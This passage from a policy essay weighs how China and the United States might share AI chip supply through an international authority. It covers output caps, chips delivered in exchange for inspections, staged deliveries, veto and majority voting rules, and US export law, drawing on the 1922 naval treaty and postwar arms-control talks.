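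Limits on output would not require anyone to transfer property, but China and the United States would disagree about what counted as fair. China could reasonably reject an equal percentage cut because it would preserve the American lead, and the United States could reasonably reject an equal limit for each country because it would remove that lead. The naval powers faced the same problem in 1922, when Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American or British tonnage in battleships. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

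Chips for inspection has better prospects because China would keep its own plants as insurance. The authority could set China's total supply and deliver only what China did not make itself. If the total were 4.8 million H100-equivalents a year and China made 880,000, the authority would deliver about 3.9 million. China's real concession would be accepting the ceiling, because deliveries would shrink as its output grew, and once it could make the full 4.8 million itself, it would have to stop expanding or leave the arrangement.

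The United States would still have serious objections. A supply of that size would nearly double China's estimated stock of AI computing power in one year, and unreported production would increase the stock further. Washington might agree only if it feared an unrestrained race more than a stronger China, or if the delivered chips had hardware controls that Beijing would find hard to accept.

Small steps could reduce the risk of going first. Wallace similarly wanted each Soviet concession to bring a visible return. The two sides could begin by exchanging production records on the same day. China would then admit inspectors to a few plants in the month that deliveries began. If deliveries equalled 3.9 million H100s a year, each month's share would be about 325,000, or a little over 1 per cent of the estimated American stock. If either side stopped cooperating, the other would have given up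 only a small part of what it had promised. If China also made a commitment on gallium and rare earths, both sides would have something to withhold.

Voting rules could follow the same division. China and the United States could each veto changes to the total chip supply or China's share of it. Members other than the accused country would decide on inspections and findings of cheating by majority vote. The Soviet Union accepted majority decisions on routine inspections in 1946. China would take a greater risk than the Soviet Union would have, because a hostile majority could stop its chip deliveries, but its own plants would still be running.

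The authority could carry out this bargain without owning fabs, by buying finished accelerators and leaving TSMC with its shareholders. Taiwan would also give up much less. Owning fabs would make deliveries somewhat more reliable, since a private company might put other customers first. But ownership would not protect deliveries from American export rules, which cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American equipment or software. Congress would therefore have to exempt the authority's deliveries before China gave up anything substantial, and China would have to accept that a later Congress could repeal the exemption.
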